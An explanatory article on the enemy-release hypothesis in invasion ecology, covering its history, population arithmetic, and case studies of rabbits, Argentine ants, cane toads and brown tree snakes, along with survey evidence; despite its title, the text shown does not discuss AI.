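# Enemy release in invasive species, and whether AI heuristics can run away in the same way

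## What is enemy release, and how can unchanged behaviour cause explosive growth?

Enemy release is an explanation for why some species that attract little notice where they evolved spread explosively once people carry them elsewhere. The idea is that the species has left behind predators, parasites or diseases that used to kill many of its members or limit their breeding. For example, the nodding thistle (*Carduus nutans*), a spiny plant native to Europe and Asia, has invaded the Americas and Oceania. In its native range, insects eat its seeds. *Enemy escape*, a review by Mlynarek and colleagues (2017), reports that removing those insects raised the population's growth more than 2.5-fold. A thistle that arrives without the insects can therefore become a pest without any change in how it sets seed.

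Ecologists call a species *introduced* if people have carried it, on purpose or not, to a region it did not reach by itself. An *invasive* species is an introduced species that spreads widely and does harm. Most introduced species never become invasive. Usage varies a little. Alpert, in *The advantages and disadvantages of being introduced*, includes harm to the organisms already present in the definition of a biological invasion, while Mlynarek and colleagues call any introduced species invasive if it builds up its density or expands its range. A species' native range is where it evolved, and its introduced range is where people carried it.

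A *natural enemy* is a predator, herbivore, parasite or pathogen that lowers a species' survival or reproduction. Competitors for food, light or space can also hold a population down, but ecologists usually count them separately. Specialist enemies attack one species or a few related ones, and generalists attack many. A species introduced across an ocean can easily leave its specialist enemies behind, but generalists of some kind live almost everywhere.

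*Regulation* means that losses rise as a population grows and so hold it near some level. Predators can kill prey without regulating them. Foxes that take ten rabbits a year, whether there are 50 rabbits or 5,000, remove a fifth of the small population but only 0.2% of the large one, which is too little to stop it from growing. Foxes do regulate rabbits if they breed faster when rabbits are plentiful and then take a larger share of them.

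A *heuristic* is a behaviour that works well in the setting that shaped it and involves no plan for its larger effects, such as breeding whenever there is food. The word usually describes people's rules of thumb, but it also fits animals' habits reasonably well and, more loosely, the way plants seed.

### From "explosions" to "reduced pressure"

The idea of enemy release is older than the term. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Description*, trace it to the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung, who wrote in 1915 that newly introduced plants usually spread so strongly because their natural competitors, and often certain enemies, are missing from the new area. Thellung put competitors first, but later versions of the hypothesis mostly dropped them.

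The British ecologist Charles Elton reached a similar view in *Animal Ecology* (1927), where he attributed the gypsy moth's increase in North America to the lack of the parasites that keep its numbers low in Europe. He also observed that many of the most striking sudden increases in animals happen after a species arrives in a country new to it. Daniel Simberloff and Anthony Ricciardi recall this remark in their introduction to the 2020 edition of Elton's book on invasions.

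*The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* appeared in 1958 and grew out of three BBC radio talks. In it, Elton called such increases "ecological explosions" because in an explosion, forces break free of other forces that had restrained them. His idea of restraint allows for large swings in numbers and does not require a fixed balance of nature. Simberloff and Ricciardi point out in *Foreword to Chapter Six* that Elton had flatly denied that such a balance exists, because the numbers of wild animals vary constantly and irregularly.

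Elton's explosions also include cases other than enemy release. One is the chestnut blight, a fungus that reached the United States from Asia on nursery plants and had killed most American chestnuts outside the extreme south by 1950. In Asia the fungus does its host no harm, because the trees there evolved alongside it and are resistant. American chestnuts had no such resistance, so the fungus spread by meeting defenceless hosts rather than by losing its own predators or parasites.

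Researchers rarely cited Elton's book until the early 1990s, after an international research programme in the 1980s had turned invasions into a field of study. For the hypothesis itself, ecologists now usually cite a 2002 paper by Keane and Crawley, whose central term was regulation. They proposed that a plant species introduced to a new region should experience less regulation by herbivores and other natural enemies, and should therefore become more widespread and abundant.

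As other researchers extended the idea to animals, the wording loosened. By 2012 a common version was that the absence of enemies in the introduced range is a cause of invasion success. In 2024 Heger and colleagues revised this to "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." They replaced "absence" because introduced species rarely live without any enemies. By "pressure" they mean a combination of the number of enemy species, the number of individual enemies, and the damage each one does. A species can thus experience release while plenty of animals still eat it. They changed "is a cause of" to "contributes to" for a more technical reason, to match the vocabularies that computers use to process scientific claims, but the new wording also leaves room for other causes.

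Heger (2022) explains how enemy release works in *What are ecological mechanisms*. Transport leaves enemies behind, and potential enemies in the introduced range do not recognise the newcomer as food or as a host. A plant then loses less tissue, so it may grow larger, which helps it compete, or make more seed, which raises the population's growth rate and helps it spread. Among animals, fewer individuals die or fall ill. Any of these steps can fail even when the others occur, and the evidence is better for the early steps than for the late ones. Colautti and colleagues (2004) called enemy release the most straightforward and intuitively appealing explanation for the rapid spread of introduced species, but argued against any simple relationship between release and a species' vigour, abundance or impact.

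### What has to be true for a population to escape

Mlynarek and colleagues use "enemy escape" as an umbrella term for all cases in which a population grows rapidly or becomes unusually dense because enemies no longer regulate it. Enemy release is the form that occurs in invasions. The apple maggot fly escaped without leaving its region when it moved from hawthorn to cultivated apples in North America. Apples are so much larger than hawthorn fruit that parasitic wasps attack far fewer of the fly's larvae. In other cases people killed off a predator, so a species can escape without doing anything itself.

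For all of these cases to hold, enemies must have regulated the population before the escape, and some event must be able to break that regulation.

Ecologists argued about the first assumption for decades. In the 1950s, one camp held that enemies and competitors commonly regulate populations, and another denied it. The dispute lasted partly because the test needs long records. Woiwod and Hanski (1992) searched insect counts for density dependence, meaning growth that slows as numbers rise. They found it in 69% of 94 aphid species but only 29% of 263 moth species. When they excluded records shorter than 20 years, the figures rose to 84% and 57%, so the test had often missed regulation in short records. Their analysis could not separate enemies from other causes, such as competition for food within a species. As Mlynarek and colleagues summarise it, the view that has since prevailed is that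 enemies regulate many species at many times, but not all species and not always.

If the first assumption fails, removing enemies has no effect. Crooks and Soulé (1999) found more foxes, raccoons and skunks in forest fragments with fewer coyotes, which looks like escape from a predator. But Prange and Gehrt (2007) found that coyotes did not kill raccoons and skunks in noticeable numbers or keep them away. If that holds generally, those two species had nothing to escape from. Likewise, if the specialists that fed on an introduced species at home never limited its numbers, it could lose all of them and gain nothing.

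For invasions, the second assumption consists of three conditions. Specialist enemies from the native range mostly do not travel with the species. Specialists in the introduced range do not switch to it, or do so slowly. Generalists there cannot regulate it, even if they feed on it. Enemy release can explain a particular invader only if all three conditions hold for that species, while the general hypothesis requires only that they hold often.

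Mlynarek and colleagues call an escape *transient* if the enemies catch up and *definitive* if they do not, but they treat the two terms as ends of a continuum because probably no escape lasts forever. How long an escape lasts depends largely on what the enemies must do to catch up. When a species expands its range by its own movement, its enemies often need only follow, and they frequently restore control after a few generations. When enemies must evolve a new ability, catching up can take far longer. Some plants evolved canals of latex or resin that gum up the insects chewing on them, and their escape appears to have lasted between 10 and 180 million years, although a few insects began cutting the canals before feeding.

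In this scheme, invasions are near the definitive end. The change is large and happens on the day of arrival, and the old specialist enemies are on another continent. But a large, dense population is an opportunity for any enemy that can exploit it, so the same authors allow that new specialists may evolve and end the escape after a long time.

### The arithmetic of release

Take an invented animal species with 1.2 births per head per year. Enemies cause 0.5 deaths per head per year, and everything else (cold, accidents, old age) causes another 0.7. The *net growth rate*, which ecologists write as *r*, is births minus deaths per head per unit of time:

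*r* = 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0

The population neither grows nor shrinks. If 24 of these animals move to a place without their enemies and nothing else changes, the 0.5 disappears from the sum and *r* becomes 0.5. If *r* stays constant, a population that begins with N₀ animals has N₀ × e^(*rt*) after *t* years, where e is about 2.718. After 20 years, the 24 animals have become 24 × e¹⁰, or about 529,000.

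Partial release leads to much slower growth. If the introduced range has enemies of its own and the move prevents only a fifth of the deaths caused by enemies, the death rate from enemies falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and *r* is 0.1.

| Years after arrival | No release (*r* = 0) | A fifth of enemy deaths lifted (*r* = 0.1) | All enemy deaths lifted (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 24 | 40 | 292 |
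| 10 | 24 | 65 | 3,562 |
| 15 | 24 | 108 | 43,400 |
| 20 | 24 | 177 | 529,000 |

The two growth rates differ by a factor of five, and the populations after 20 years differ by a factor of about 3,000. This is why "reduced pressure" is a better phrase than "absence" but also vaguer, since it describes both columns on the right. An observer would call one an explosion and might not notice the other.

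This arithmetic leaves out two things. The first is that food runs out. Suppose the land can feed 10,000 animals, and growth per head falls in a straight line to zero as the population approaches that number. The fully released population then reaches about 2,600 after 10 years and 9,800 after 20, not 529,000. The partly released one is barely affected by the limit and reaches about 175. Exponential growth therefore describes the early years of an invasion fairly well but greatly overestimates the population in later years.

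The example also omits regulation. It fixes enemy deaths at 0.5 per head, whereas real regulating enemies take a larger share of a larger population. If enemy deaths per head are 0.5 at 1,000 animals and proportionally lower in smaller populations, they are only 0.012 at 24 animals, and *r* is 0.488 with the enemies present. The newcomers then multiply almost as fast as they would without enemies. The difference appears only later, when the population levels off near 1,000 with enemies but grows to the food limit of 10,000 without them. Real enemies fall somewhere between the two versions, since generalists that live mainly on other prey can take a heavy share of even a small population. Rapid growth just after arrival is therefore weak evidence of release. The level at which the population settles, compared with its level at home, is better evidence.

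Some populations may have two such levels under the same conditions. Mlynarek and colleagues discuss this as one explanation for outbreaks of native insects. At low density, enemies hold the population down. If a run of good conditions raises the numbers beyond what the enemies can control, the population climbs to a high level where food limits it. Outbreaks of the mountain pine beetle, for instance, tend to follow warm, dry summers. The population stays high even after conditions return to normal, until a second event, often the exhaustion of the food supply, reduces it far enough for the enemies to regain control.

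### How fast the front moves

An invasion also covers ground. The standard formula for the speed at which a growing population advances is

speed = 2 × √(*rD*)

where *D* measures dispersal, in square kilometres per year. If animals wander at random and *D* is 10, a typical animal ends the year about 6 km from where it began.

The formula comes from balancing growth against thinning. After *t* years, growth has multiplied the population by e^(*rt*). At a distance *x* from the starting point, random movement has thinned it by a factor of roughly e^(−*x*²/4*Dt*). The two effects cancel where *x*² = 4*rDt*², or *x* = 2*t*√(*rD*). That point is the edge of the invasion, and it moves outward by the same distance every year.

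With *D* at 10, the fully released population advances at about 4.5 km a year and the partly released one at 2 km a year. After 20 years their fronts are 89 and 40 km out. Because distance depends on the square root of the growth rate, release affects it far less than it affects numbers. A species whose enemies still cause four-fifths of the losses they once did can spread nearly half as fast as one with no enemies, but at much lower density. Weak and strong release can therefore look rather similar on maps of an invader's range.

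The formula assumes that dispersal consists of many short, random moves. A few long jumps, such as rides on lorries or ships, start new populations far ahead of the front and make the real advance faster than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that growth per head is highest where animals are scarce, which is false for many species.

### Why small populations can fail without any enemies

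In an *Allee effect*, growth per head rises with population size. It occurs wherever individuals need each other, for example to find mates, pollinate one another or watch for danger. A weak Allee effect makes small populations grow slowly, while a strong one makes populations below some threshold shrink and die out.

The invented species can illustrate the strong form. If its births depend on finding a mate, the birth rate per head could be 1.2 × N/(N + 10) in a population of N animals, which is close to the old 1.2 when there are hundreds of animals. With all enemies gone, the death rate is 0.7 per head. A population of 10 then has a birth rate of 0.6 per head and shrinks, while a population of 24 has a birth rate of about 0.85 and grows. The threshold, where births equal deaths, is 14 animals.

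Enemies change this threshold. If the new range removes only a fifth of the deaths caused by enemies, the death rate is 1.1, and the population needs more than 110 animals before it can grow. The 24 founders, which slowly became 177 in the earlier calculation, now die out. Release can therefore determine whether a small group of founders survives, as well as how fast an invasion proceeds. The number of founders matters just as much. Ecologists use the term *propagule pressure* for how many individuals people introduce and how often. A species may die out after several introductions and then grow rapidly after a larger shipment, with no change in the species or its enemies.

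### The same behaviour, with different losses

The animals in all these examples breed, wander and look for mates just as they did before. Charles Darwin made this point about introduced species in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), in a passage that Darwin Online reproduces with the wording of successive editions. He observed that nobody supposes such animals and plants suddenly became more fertile. Conditions were favourable, so there was "less destruction of the old and young", and nearly all the young could breed. His "conditions" include climate and food as well as enemies, but he attributed the increase to fewer deaths.

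In organisms that produce many offspring, a tiny drop in losses can cause explosive growth. A plant that sheds 1,000 seeds and dies exactly replaces itself if 999 of them fail. If 995 fail, the failure rate has dropped only from 99.9% to 99.5%, but each plant leaves five successors, and after five generations there are 3,125 plants for every original one. Each plant still sheds 1,000 seeds, so someone who studied only the plant would find no difference between the harmless population and the explosive one.

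A species may also breed more in its new home because the food is better or the winters are milder. A rise in births from 1.2 to 1.7 would produce the same *r* of 0.5 as the loss of all enemies, so a population count cannot distinguish the two causes. Researchers have to measure births and causes of death separately, preferably in both ranges. Behaviour may also change over time. Once enemies are gone, individuals that put less energy into defence and more into growth may do better, so the population can evolve into a stronger competitor than the one that arrived. That takes generations, however, and explosive growth can begin without it.

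This matters for heuristics in general because a heuristic contains no estimate of its total effect. Shedding 1,000 seeds works as a rule in the plant's native range because something else destroys 999 of them, and the plant has no mechanism for tracking whether that is still happening. The species' modest numbers there depend on both the rule and the losses, so they are poor evidence of what the same rule will do where losses are lower.

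## Which invaders spread by doing what they did at home?

Two of four well-studied invaders, the brown tree snake on Guam and probably the Argentine ant, spread by doing more or less what they did at home. European rabbits in Australia kept their old habits too, but only rabbits with some wild ancestry overran the continent. Cane toads changed as they crossed Australia, and those at the front now travel much faster than the toads people first released. The four also differ in what held them back at home, which was not always an enemy.

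### European rabbits in Australia

For most of its history, the European rabbit lived only in Spain, Portugal and the south of France. According to *What Are the Keys to the Adaptive Success of European Wild Rabbit*, more than 40 species of carnivore eat it in Spain and Portugal, and it makes up over half of the Spanish imperial eagle's diet and over three-quarters of the Iberian lynx's. Wild rabbits there have many predators to hide from, although these figures do not prove that predators regulate rabbit numbers.

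Leaving those predators behind was not enough to make rabbits overrun Australia. The ships that founded the British colony at Sydney landed five domestic rabbits in 1788, but no invasion soon followed. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 90 importations to the mainland before 1859, at least 30% of which led to reported releases into the wild. The vast majority of these populations died out or stayed where they were. People at the time described tame rabbits with floppy ears and fancy coats.

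In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria who wanted rabbits to hunt, asked his family in Somerset to send some. A relative later recalled that the family found only six wild rabbits, taken half-grown from nests, and added seven grey rabbits that villagers kept in hutches. These 13 rabbits probably bred before or during the 80-day voyage, because 24 arrived on Christmas Day. Within three years a newspaper reported thousands of "Austin rabbits", and in 1865 Austin reported killing 20,000 on his estate. Their descendants spread at about 100 km a year, the fastest colonisation on record for an introduced mammal. In 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of the species' range in Spain and Portugal.

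Growth from 24 rabbits to 2,400 in three years would mean a net growth rate of about 1.5, three times that of the previous section's invented species with no enemies. Even at that rate, the front-speed formula gives 100 km a year only if a typical rabbit ends each year more than 70 km from where it began. Rabbits do not wander that far, so people probably carried many of them ahead of the front. Settlers had often moved rabbits around the country before.

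To find out what set off the invasion, Alves and colleagues sequenced the protein-coding genes of 187 rabbits: 62 from mainland Australia and the rest from Tasmania, New Zealand, Britain, France and domestic breeds. If a change in the Australian environment set it off, several of the scattered local populations should have expanded, and today's rabbits would have various origins. They should share one origin if the invasion began with the arrival of a particular stock. Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 belonged to a single genetic group that spanned thousands of kilometres. Genetic diversity in this group declines with distance from Austin's estate, as would happen if a few animals at a time repeatedly founded new populations. Its rare gene variants also match those of wild rabbits from south-west England, where Austin's family caught theirs.

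An earlier genetic study had concluded that the invasion came from several introductions. Alves and colleagues reply that the study had no samples from the ancestral European and domestic populations, and that its large sample of Sydney rabbits, which do have a separate origin, may have hidden the pattern. A single origin now looks well supported, but it is less certain why this stock succeeded.

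Alves and colleagues attribute the success of Austin's rabbits to their wild ancestry. Domestic rabbits are less fearful, and when they go wild they thrive mostly on islands, where there are often fewer predators. The history of rabbits in Tasmania and New Zealand gives this explanation some support. Rabbits lived in both places for decades without becoming serious pests, then multiplied in the 1860s, at about the time wild stock arrived. In 1869 Tasmania's surveyor general remarked that the increase had coincided with a change to the grey coat of wild English rabbits. A rabbit from Cattai, near Sydney, is harder to explain, because it was mostly of wild British descent but belonged to a population that never spread. Its ancestors may have arrived after Austin's rabbits had occupied the surrounding land, but one animal is too little evidence to settle the matter.

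Enemies were still relevant. Graziers killed predators and opened up pasture that fed the rabbits. *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia* lists dingoes and quolls (small marsupial carnivores) among the animals that settlers marked for destruction. Alves and colleagues cite extensive evidence that predators control rabbits in Australia, and *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that a virus released in 1950 cut rabbit numbers by over 90%. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* points out that mild winters may also have helped rabbits by letting them breed all year.

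But the domestic rabbits of 1788 had also left the lynx and the eagle behind, and they did not spread. Plausibly, Australia's own predators could control tame rabbits but not wary ones. If so, Austin's rabbits succeeded partly because they still had the habits that European predators had selected for. Rabbits have since evolved body shapes that cope better with heat, but the population explosion was under way within three years of the arrival of Austin's rabbits, too soon for much evolution in Australia to have caused it.

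### Argentine ants

Argentine ants decide whom to fight by scent, which comes from a genetically influenced blend of waxy compounds on their bodies. John Whitfield explains in *Ant geopolitics* that a young worker learns the scent of its own colony. From then on it feeds and defends ants that carry that scent, and rejects or attacks the others. Colonies grow by budding, in which a mated queen walks out of the nest with some workers and founds another nearby. The two nests stay friendly. Biologists call a network of such nests a *supercolony*, and nothing in the scent rule limits its size.

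In their native range, Argentine ant supercolonies limit each other's spread. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range*, found 11 supercolonies along a 3 km line, from 1 m to 515 m wide. By comparing samples from 1999 and 2005, they calculated that about a third of the supercolonies were replaced by others each year, probably because of strong competition between them.

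Suppose a ship carries a few queens and workers from one of these supercolonies to a port where the species does not occur. Their descendants share a scent, so their nests don't fight each other, and the colony can keep budding without meeting a hostile neighbor. The ants follow the same rule that kept colonies small and at war at home, but now the colony keeps growing. The largest, according to Mark Moffett's *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (2012), stretches for 1,000 km in California, 6,000 km in Europe and 2,800 km in Australia. The ants traveled long distances in ships and cargo, especially in the soil around the roots of potted plants. Whitfield writes that within about 150 years the species reached nearly every region with hot, dry summers and cool, wet winters.

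Fighting is also less of a burden on a large colony, because a smaller share of its ground lies near the border. In a circular colony 25 m across, 96% of the ground is within 10 m of the border, compared with 8% in a colony 500 m across and 0.04% in one 100 km across. So nearly all the ants in a huge supercolony live where they will never meet an enemy of their own species. They can put their effort into collecting food, raising young and overwhelming the native ants.

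To find out which ants accept each other, researchers put workers from different nests together and record whether they ignore, inspect or attack one another. Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues (1999) compared the two ranges in *Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations* to test whether reduced aggression explains the ant's success. They and later researchers found many mutually hostile colonies in Argentina, but found that nests in California and southern Europe rarely fought. Moffett reports that an ant moved from one continent to another joins the local ants of the same supercolony after, at most, a brief inspection.

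The introduced ants can still fight, though. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* describes tests in which South African workers were aggressive in every pairing that involved one particular nest, but rarely in other pairings. That nest's scent differed most from the rest. California's giant supercolony borders a small rival north of San Diego. Whitfield reports that researchers who watched this border for six months in 2004 estimated that 15 million ants died on a front a few centimetres wide and several kilometres long.

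Biologists have disagreed about why the introduced colonies are so large. *Reduced genetic variation and the success of an invasive species* (Tsutsui, Suarez and colleagues, 2000) pointed to a genetic bottleneck, in which the few founders carried only a small part of the species' variation. On this view, their descendants smell too alike to tell nests apart. A short report in Genome Biology (2000) suggested that introducing new gene variants might restore enough aggression to give the native ants a chance.

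Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, described two huge supercolonies in southern Europe and proposed another cause, which involves enemy release. According to innovations-report's *Ants create united Europe*, they speculated that ants without their old predators and parasites reach higher densities, which makes cooperation more beneficial than conflict, even between unrelated nests. Both explanations assume that distant nests became friendly after the ants left home.

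Later work in Argentina undermined that assumption. In *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant*, Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) found that native ants already live in supercolonies of unrelated members, which differ from the introduced supercolonies in no important way except size. If so, no new behaviour had to evolve. The low genetic diversity abroad is also less puzzling. Whitfield notes that a single colony in Argentina is as genetically diverse as California's whole supercolony, which is about what we would expect if California's ants are one greatly enlarged Argentine colony.

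The hostile groups abroad fit this account too. *Divide and conquer* traces Europe's two supercolonies to separate introductions from different parts of the native range. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* cites evidence of at least seven founding events from Argentina and a probable shared origin for the dominant supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California. On this account, the bottleneck was real but mattered mainly because it left rival colonies behind. Scents may also have blurred somewhat.

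Other ant species can also take the place of the missing rivals. In the south-eastern United States, red fire ants, another South American invader, seem to have kept the Argentine ant from forming a single vast supercolony like the one in California.

### Cane toads in Australia

In 1935 people brought 101 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles but spread across Australia's tropical north. They hunt insects by night and shelter in damp places by day, much as they do in north-eastern South America, where the species evolved. But their movements have changed. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that they advanced 1 to 15 km a year in the first decades and 55 to 60 km a year more recently.

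One South American enemy came with the toads, a lungworm, which is a parasitic nematode that feeds on blood in the lungs. *Does a biological invasion modify host immune responses to parasite infection?* reports that at least one of the 101 toads had it. The worm's eggs pass through the toad's gut, and the larvae wait in moist soil until they can crawl into another toad through thin skin, for example around the eyes. According to *Wildfires modify the parasite loads of invasive cane toads*, field experiments that altered the number of worms in free-ranging toads found that the worms strongly reduced survival.

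*Enemy escape* notes, from a 2010 study, that the lungworm has spread widely in Australia but lags behind the toads' advancing front. This is probably because its larvae need a steady supply of toads on the same damp ground, while toads at the front are few and soon move on. Australian frogs have a lungworm of their own, but it does not infect the toads. So toads at the front have fewer parasites for a while, even though the lungworm crossed the ocean with them. This is enemy release, but it ends in each place when the lungworm arrives.

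The toads themselves have changed. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that radio-tracked toads moved less than 10 m a night on average in areas colonised long ago, and more than 200 m a night at the invasion front. To rule out the effect of different surroundings, researchers also bred toads from both areas in captivity and raised the young under identical conditions. The offspring of front toads still moved further and in straighter lines, so at least part of the difference is inherited. *The accelerating anuran* reports that toads filmed on raceways also differed by region in their hops and take-offs, including toads raised in captivity.

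The process behind it is called *spatial sorting*. The toads that travel furthest reach the edge of the range first, so they mate mainly with each other. Their young inherit a tendency to travel far, the furthest travellers among them form the next front, and the sorting repeats in every generation. It can work even if fast toads leave no more offspring than slow ones, because it depends on which toads meet and mate. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed the prediction, but most field studies rely on less direct evidence.

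The lungworm's lag behind the toads probably contributes to the acceleration, but the speed of a front rises only with the square root of the growth rate. To take the toads from 15 to 60 km a year, release from the worm would have to multiply their growth rate by 16, which is a lot to expect from the absence of one parasite. By contrast, the front moves four times as fast if toads end the year four times as far from where they started. Straight paths matter because a toad that covers 200 m a night needs 275 nights in one direction to advance 55 km.

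Fast travel may harm the toads. In 2007, researchers noticed that spinal arthritis seemed more common at the invasion front and blamed the toads' exertions. Another team examined more than 2,400 toads from 25 sites and concluded that local climate was the more likely cause. The two groups then reanalysed the data together in *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* and linked the disease to both exertion and climate.

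### Brown tree snakes on Guam

The brown tree snake is native to eastern Indonesia, New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and the northern and eastern coasts of Australia. It reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, soon after the Second World War, probably in salvaged military equipment. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* puts the founding population at ten snakes or fewer, possibly one pregnant female. The snake climbs well, hunts at night by both ambush and active search, and eats almost anything, including chicken bones and raw hamburger.

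By the 1960s birds had vanished from the southern third of Guam, and by the end of the 1970s from the southern two-thirds. Biologists first suspected pesticides or disease. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) describes an experiment with traps baited with live birds. Snakes took very many of the bait birds in areas where wild birds had declined, but few or none where wild birds were stable. The snake's spread across the island also matched the birds' disappearance. *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds* reports fairly healthy bird populations on three nearby islands. By October 1996 only three of Guam's 12 native forest birds survived in the wild.

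Many ornithologists at first doubted, with some reason, that a snake could do this. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) explains that food usually limits snake numbers and that snakes rarely limit their prey. Large snakes away from water or dens reach at most 1 to 10 per hectare. On Guam, the brown tree snake peaked at about 100 per hectare, when a hectare of the forest could have held at most about 26 birds.

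The snake reached those numbers without breeding fast, since a clutch usually has only three or four eggs. If ten snakes in 1950 had become 50 per hectare across the whole island by 1985, their growth rate would have averaged about 0.36 a year, roughly a quarter of the early rate of Austin's rabbits. That was enough because food did not run out. Rodda and colleagues fenced off small plots of forest, stripped out the vegetation and counted the lizards. They found over 13,000 per hectare where snakes were present and nearly 20,000 where people had removed the snakes a year before, compared with 57 per hectare in an earlier count in Peruvian rainforest.

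Much of this prey was also easy to catch. Ecologists call prey *naive* if it fails to recognise a predator or defend itself because the two did not evolve together. Savidge saw an example when a snake got into an aviary where six bridled white-eyes, small native songbirds, slept side by side on a branch. When she found the snake, it had eaten three of the birds, and the other three still sat next to its snout. Birds in other places wake or fly off when a predator takes a neighbour.

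One night in an aviary is weak evidence, but Rodda and colleagues regard the lack of shared history as the most impressive of the proposed explanations. It cannot explain everything, since introduced birds also declined on Guam. With four snakes to every bird, even a bird that was good at avoiding snakes may have had a poor chance of surviving. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems*, add that other introduced animals, which had evolved alongside such predators, kept up their numbers and remained a source of food for the snakes. The snake population therefore did not collapse when the native prey ran out, as it might have if the snakes had eaten only birds.

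Rodda and colleagues found little in the brown tree snake's behaviour that was unique to Guam or even to the species. Its close relatives have similarly broad diets, and hundreds of other snake species climb trees. On Guam it has bitten sleeping babies, apparently trying to eat them, but some Asian snakes also attack sleeping people. The researchers concluded that conditions on the island may have contributed as much to the snake's success as its own traits did.

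### Which of these cases are enemy release

| Invader | What held it down at home | What differed in the new place | Did its behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European rabbit | Probably predators, at least in part | Fewer predators and more pasture; after 1859, wild stock | Not noticeably, but earlier arrivals were tamer |
| Argentine ant | Mainly rival colonies | No rival colonies | Probably not |
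| Cane toad | Uncertain; the lungworm is one enemy | The lungworm lags behind the front | Yes, toads at the front travel further |
| Brown tree snake | Probably food | Abundant prey, much of it defenceless | No sign of it |

Only the toads and the rabbits fit enemy release in the strict sense. Toads at the invasion front fit it until the lungworm reaches them. The rabbits fit it in part, because graziers removed their predators, but rabbits with the wrong ancestry did not benefit.

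The Argentine ant escaped from rivals. Thellung would have counted this as enemy release, but most later versions of the hypothesis do not. If this explanation is right, giving the ants back their old parasites might do little, while a colony with a different scent could stop them where their territories meet.

The snake gained food, and a predator that eats well can raise more young even if it still has all its enemies. Similarly, chestnut blight spread because American trees had no resistance to it. Such an advantage can shrink as the victims die out or evolve defences, even if no enemy of the invader arrives.

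The toads' acceleration is different again, because it is now partly caused by traits of the toads themselves. If toads from the invasion front were released among the slower toads of eastern Queensland, they would probably still travel further than their neighbours, as their captive-bred young do.

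## Do introduced species lose their enemies, and does the loss make them spread?

Most introduced species have fewer kinds of enemies in their introduced range than in their native range, and many suffer less damage. The evidence that losing enemies makes their populations grow faster is much weaker. Case studies of famous invaders cannot settle the question, because researchers choose those species for having spread. A fair test needs many species, including some that never became pests.

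Enemy release combines three claims: an introduced species has fewer enemies, it therefore suffers less damage, and its population therefore grows faster or settles at a higher level. Colautti and colleagues use "release" only when the population benefits, and call a mere drop in the number of enemy species "enemy reduction". Many other researchers use "release" for all three claims, so two reports of release can refer to quite different things.

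Losing some enemy species does not always reduce the damage to an introduced species, because the enemies that remain can become more common. Colautti and colleagues cite a survey of marine animals in which introduced populations had fewer parasite species than native ones, but infections were on average more than twice as common. Even when damage does fall, the population may not grow faster. If insects stop eating a plant's seeds but seedlings already crowd every patch of bare ground, the extra seeds produce no extra plants.

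### Two ways to compare

Researchers have mostly used two kinds of survey. A *biogeographic* survey compares one species in its native and introduced ranges. A *community* survey compares introduced species with native species in the same place.

Biogeographic surveys avoid the problem that different species naturally attract different numbers of enemies. But the native and introduced ranges also differ in climate, soil and much else, and the count of enemies in the native range can exaggerate the loss. Suppose 40 species of insect eat a plant somewhere in Europe, but only 15 of them live near the port its seeds left from, and 10 species eat it in Australia, where the seeds arrived. The plant has lost 75% of its enemies compared with Europe as a whole, but only a third compared with the population it came from. Biologists may also have searched harder in the native range. Colautti and colleagues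 mention a random sample of 26 studies on the parasites of rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, all of which have invaded much of the world. Only five of the studies dealt with parasites in the introduced ranges.

In a community survey, all the plants or animals share the same weather and local enemies, but the native species are a poor guide to how much damage the introduced species suffered at home. If insects ate 30% of a plant's leaves at home and eat 10% in its new range, damage has fallen by two-thirds. But if the native plants around it also lose 10%, the survey finds no release. If a plant has always lost 5% of its leaves and now grows among natives that lose 10%, the survey finds a release that did not happen. Researchers can reduce both errors, but not eliminate them, by comparing species from the same genus, which tend to have similar defences.

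Community surveys are still useful because an introduced plant competes with its new neighbours, not with its relatives at home. It gains an advantage over those neighbours only if it suffers less from enemies than they do.

The answer depends strongly on the type of survey. When Colautti and colleagues reviewed 25 studies in 2004, 11 of the 12 biogeographic studies gave enemy release at least partial support. Only four of the 13 community studies did, and another four found evidence against it. One of the latter covered 767 grass species in the United States and found that introduced grasses had more pathogen species than native ones.

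### What the surveys found

The largest compilation so far is *How strong is enemy release?* (Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. It includes 691 measurements from plants, animals and algae around the world. In 311 biogeographic comparisons, introduced populations faced on average 30% of the enemy pressure that the same species faced at home. In 380 community comparisons, introduced species faced on average 57% of the pressure on related native species.

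The results behind these averages vary a lot. In 36% of the comparisons, the introduced population was under more pressure than the one it was compared with. Release was also stronger in fish and molluscs than in insects and algae. The averages combine several kinds of measurement, so the 30% does not mean that damage falls by 70%. When Zeng and colleagues separated the measurements, they found strong release for enemy diversity and intermediate release for damage. They found no significant release for host fitness, which is how well the host survives and reproduces, so chance could plausibly explain the difference there.

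A nonsignificant result does not rule out an effect. Fitness depends on many things besides enemies, so a modest benefit is hard to detect. But the evidence is weaker at the step that matters most for invasions, and even fitness is only a proxy for population growth.

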